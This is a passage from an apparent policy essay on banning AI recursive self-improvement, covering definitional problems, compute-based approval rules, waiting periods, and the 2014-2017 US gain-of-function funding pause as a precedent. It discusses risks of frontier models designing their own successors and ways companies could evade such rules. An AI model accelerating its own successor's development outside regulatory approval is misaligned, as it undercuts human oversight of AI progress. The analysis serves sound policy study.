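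A ban like this would let every existing model stay in service. Customers could keep using Model A, and the developer could use Model B to write its payroll software, but not to design its next model. People who had downloaded Model D would notice nothing unless they were doing large-scale AI research. In the table of leaks, the ban might keep the share at one-third when it would otherwise have doubled each year, a difference of about 19 index points over three years.

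By itself, however, the ban would not be a halt, because a company could still train a much larger model if people designed the run. A halt would also need limits on training and on upgrades like Model C.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would also need to define the term. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his bill with Sanders, but Reason notes that the bill uses the term only once and does not define it. There is no obvious place to draw the line, because a model can contribute by correcting an engineer's code, generating training data, choosing the next experiment, or running a whole research programme on its own.

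A definition that covered only AI working without people would miss the problem that prompted the proposal, because the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic happened with researchers in charge. A company could also get around it by having an employee click "approve" before each experiment. But a definition that covered any help from AI would forbid ordinary AI coding tools, which engineers at AI companies now use for most of their code, including the code for safety tests.

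Congress could avoid arguments about particular tasks by forbidding research that AI has made more than, say, twice as fast. But METR's estimates of the speedup at Anthropic varied so much with the method that prosecutors and defendants could each find one that supported their case. The company would also already have the better models by the time anyone had measured a doubling in speed.

A more workable rule would combine a list of tasks with a limit on scale. A company would need the regulator's approval to use more than a set amount of computing power when a frontier model designs training methods, runs training experiments or generates training data for another frontier model. The limit would count all the computing power used, including what it takes to run the model. A company could still have a model fix a bug, but would need permission to have a thousand agents test new training methods.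 The rule should apply to any sufficiently capable model, including a downloaded Model D, or companies would switch models to avoid it. Inspectors would have to read internal logs to enforce it, and some companies would describe capability research as product work.

Amodei's waiting period addresses the same gap by delaying the use of a new model to build its successor. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed starting the period only when the company releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026) summarises the reasoning in *Dwarkesh on public model release*: releasing a powerful model is risky, but using it for self-improvement is riskier, so a company that does not trust its model enough to release it should not use it to build the next one.

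Patel's condition would require Model B to be released publicly, so outsiders could test it before it did much more research. It would also reward companies for releasing models early, which could increase misuse. And a model might be safe for customers to use with filters but unsafe with access to a company's training code. Under a default halt, the condition would work better as a minimum requirement. Before applying to use a model for AI research, a developer would need an accepted safety case for its public release, but would not have to release it.

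### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has already tried halting one kind of research, called gain-of-function research, while the rest of the field continued. Scientists doing this research modify a virus or other organism to give it new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. They do this partly to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. In 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government decided to reconsider the risks.

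On 17 October 2014, the U.S. government stopped new federal funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause was to last until officials adopted a new policy, which they hoped to do in less than a year.

The pause had wide exemptions. It did not apply to influenza surveillance, testing of natural viruses, computer modelling, or work on isolated genes that produced no infectious virus. It also did not bind privately funded laboratories, which the government only encouraged to stop. In a list of answers published that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said that affected work under federal contracts had ended, but that scientists with existing grants could decide whether to pause. The head of a funding agency could also exempt research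 urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects that might be affected. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the number at 21, of which 10 received exceptions over the following years, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Those 10 could resume before the pause ended. Exceptions depended on how urgently the country needed the research, not on whether the laboratory had proved it safe. An AI halt with the same exception clause would be under much greater pressure, because every frontier company could claim that national security required its next model.

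Some of these exemptions did not weaken the pause. Scientists could move to working with computer models of viruses or isolated genes without recreating the danger, because neither can infect anyone. The gaps for private money and existing grants were more serious because they allowed the same experiments to continue. AI has fewer harmless exemptions, because a better training method discovered in a small experiment can later make a large model more dangerous.

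The wording also caused trouble, because officials had to predict an experiment's result to know whether the pause covered it. NIH's first letters asked the scientists to assess their own projects. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a disputed case from about two years into the pause. EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation working with a laboratory in Wuhan, proposed inserting fragments of bat coronaviruses into clones of the MERS virus and testing whether the resulting viruses could infect human cells. NIH's grant managers flagged the experiments, but they and a review committee eventually decided that the pause did not apply.

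U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, and the decision may have been a fair reading of the rule. But the decision still shows that a rule covering only work researchers expect to be dangerous depends heavily on their forecasts. AI developers are no better at forecasting what a training run will produce. A default halt reduces this problem by requiring permission for any run above a certain size, whatever the developer expects from it.

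The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after more than three years. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) describes the system that replaced it. A multidisciplinary panel would review each proposal likely to create, transfer or use a pathogen that scientists had made more dangerous and that could cause a pandemic. The review covered any such pathogen, while the pause had covered only three groups of viruses, but it still applied only to research seeking government funding.

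The pause worked as a way to buy time, though the government needed three times as long as it had planned. Officials studied the risks and adopted a broader policy before they lifted the freeze on new funding. But in May 2025, President Trump ordered another pause on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote stricter rules.
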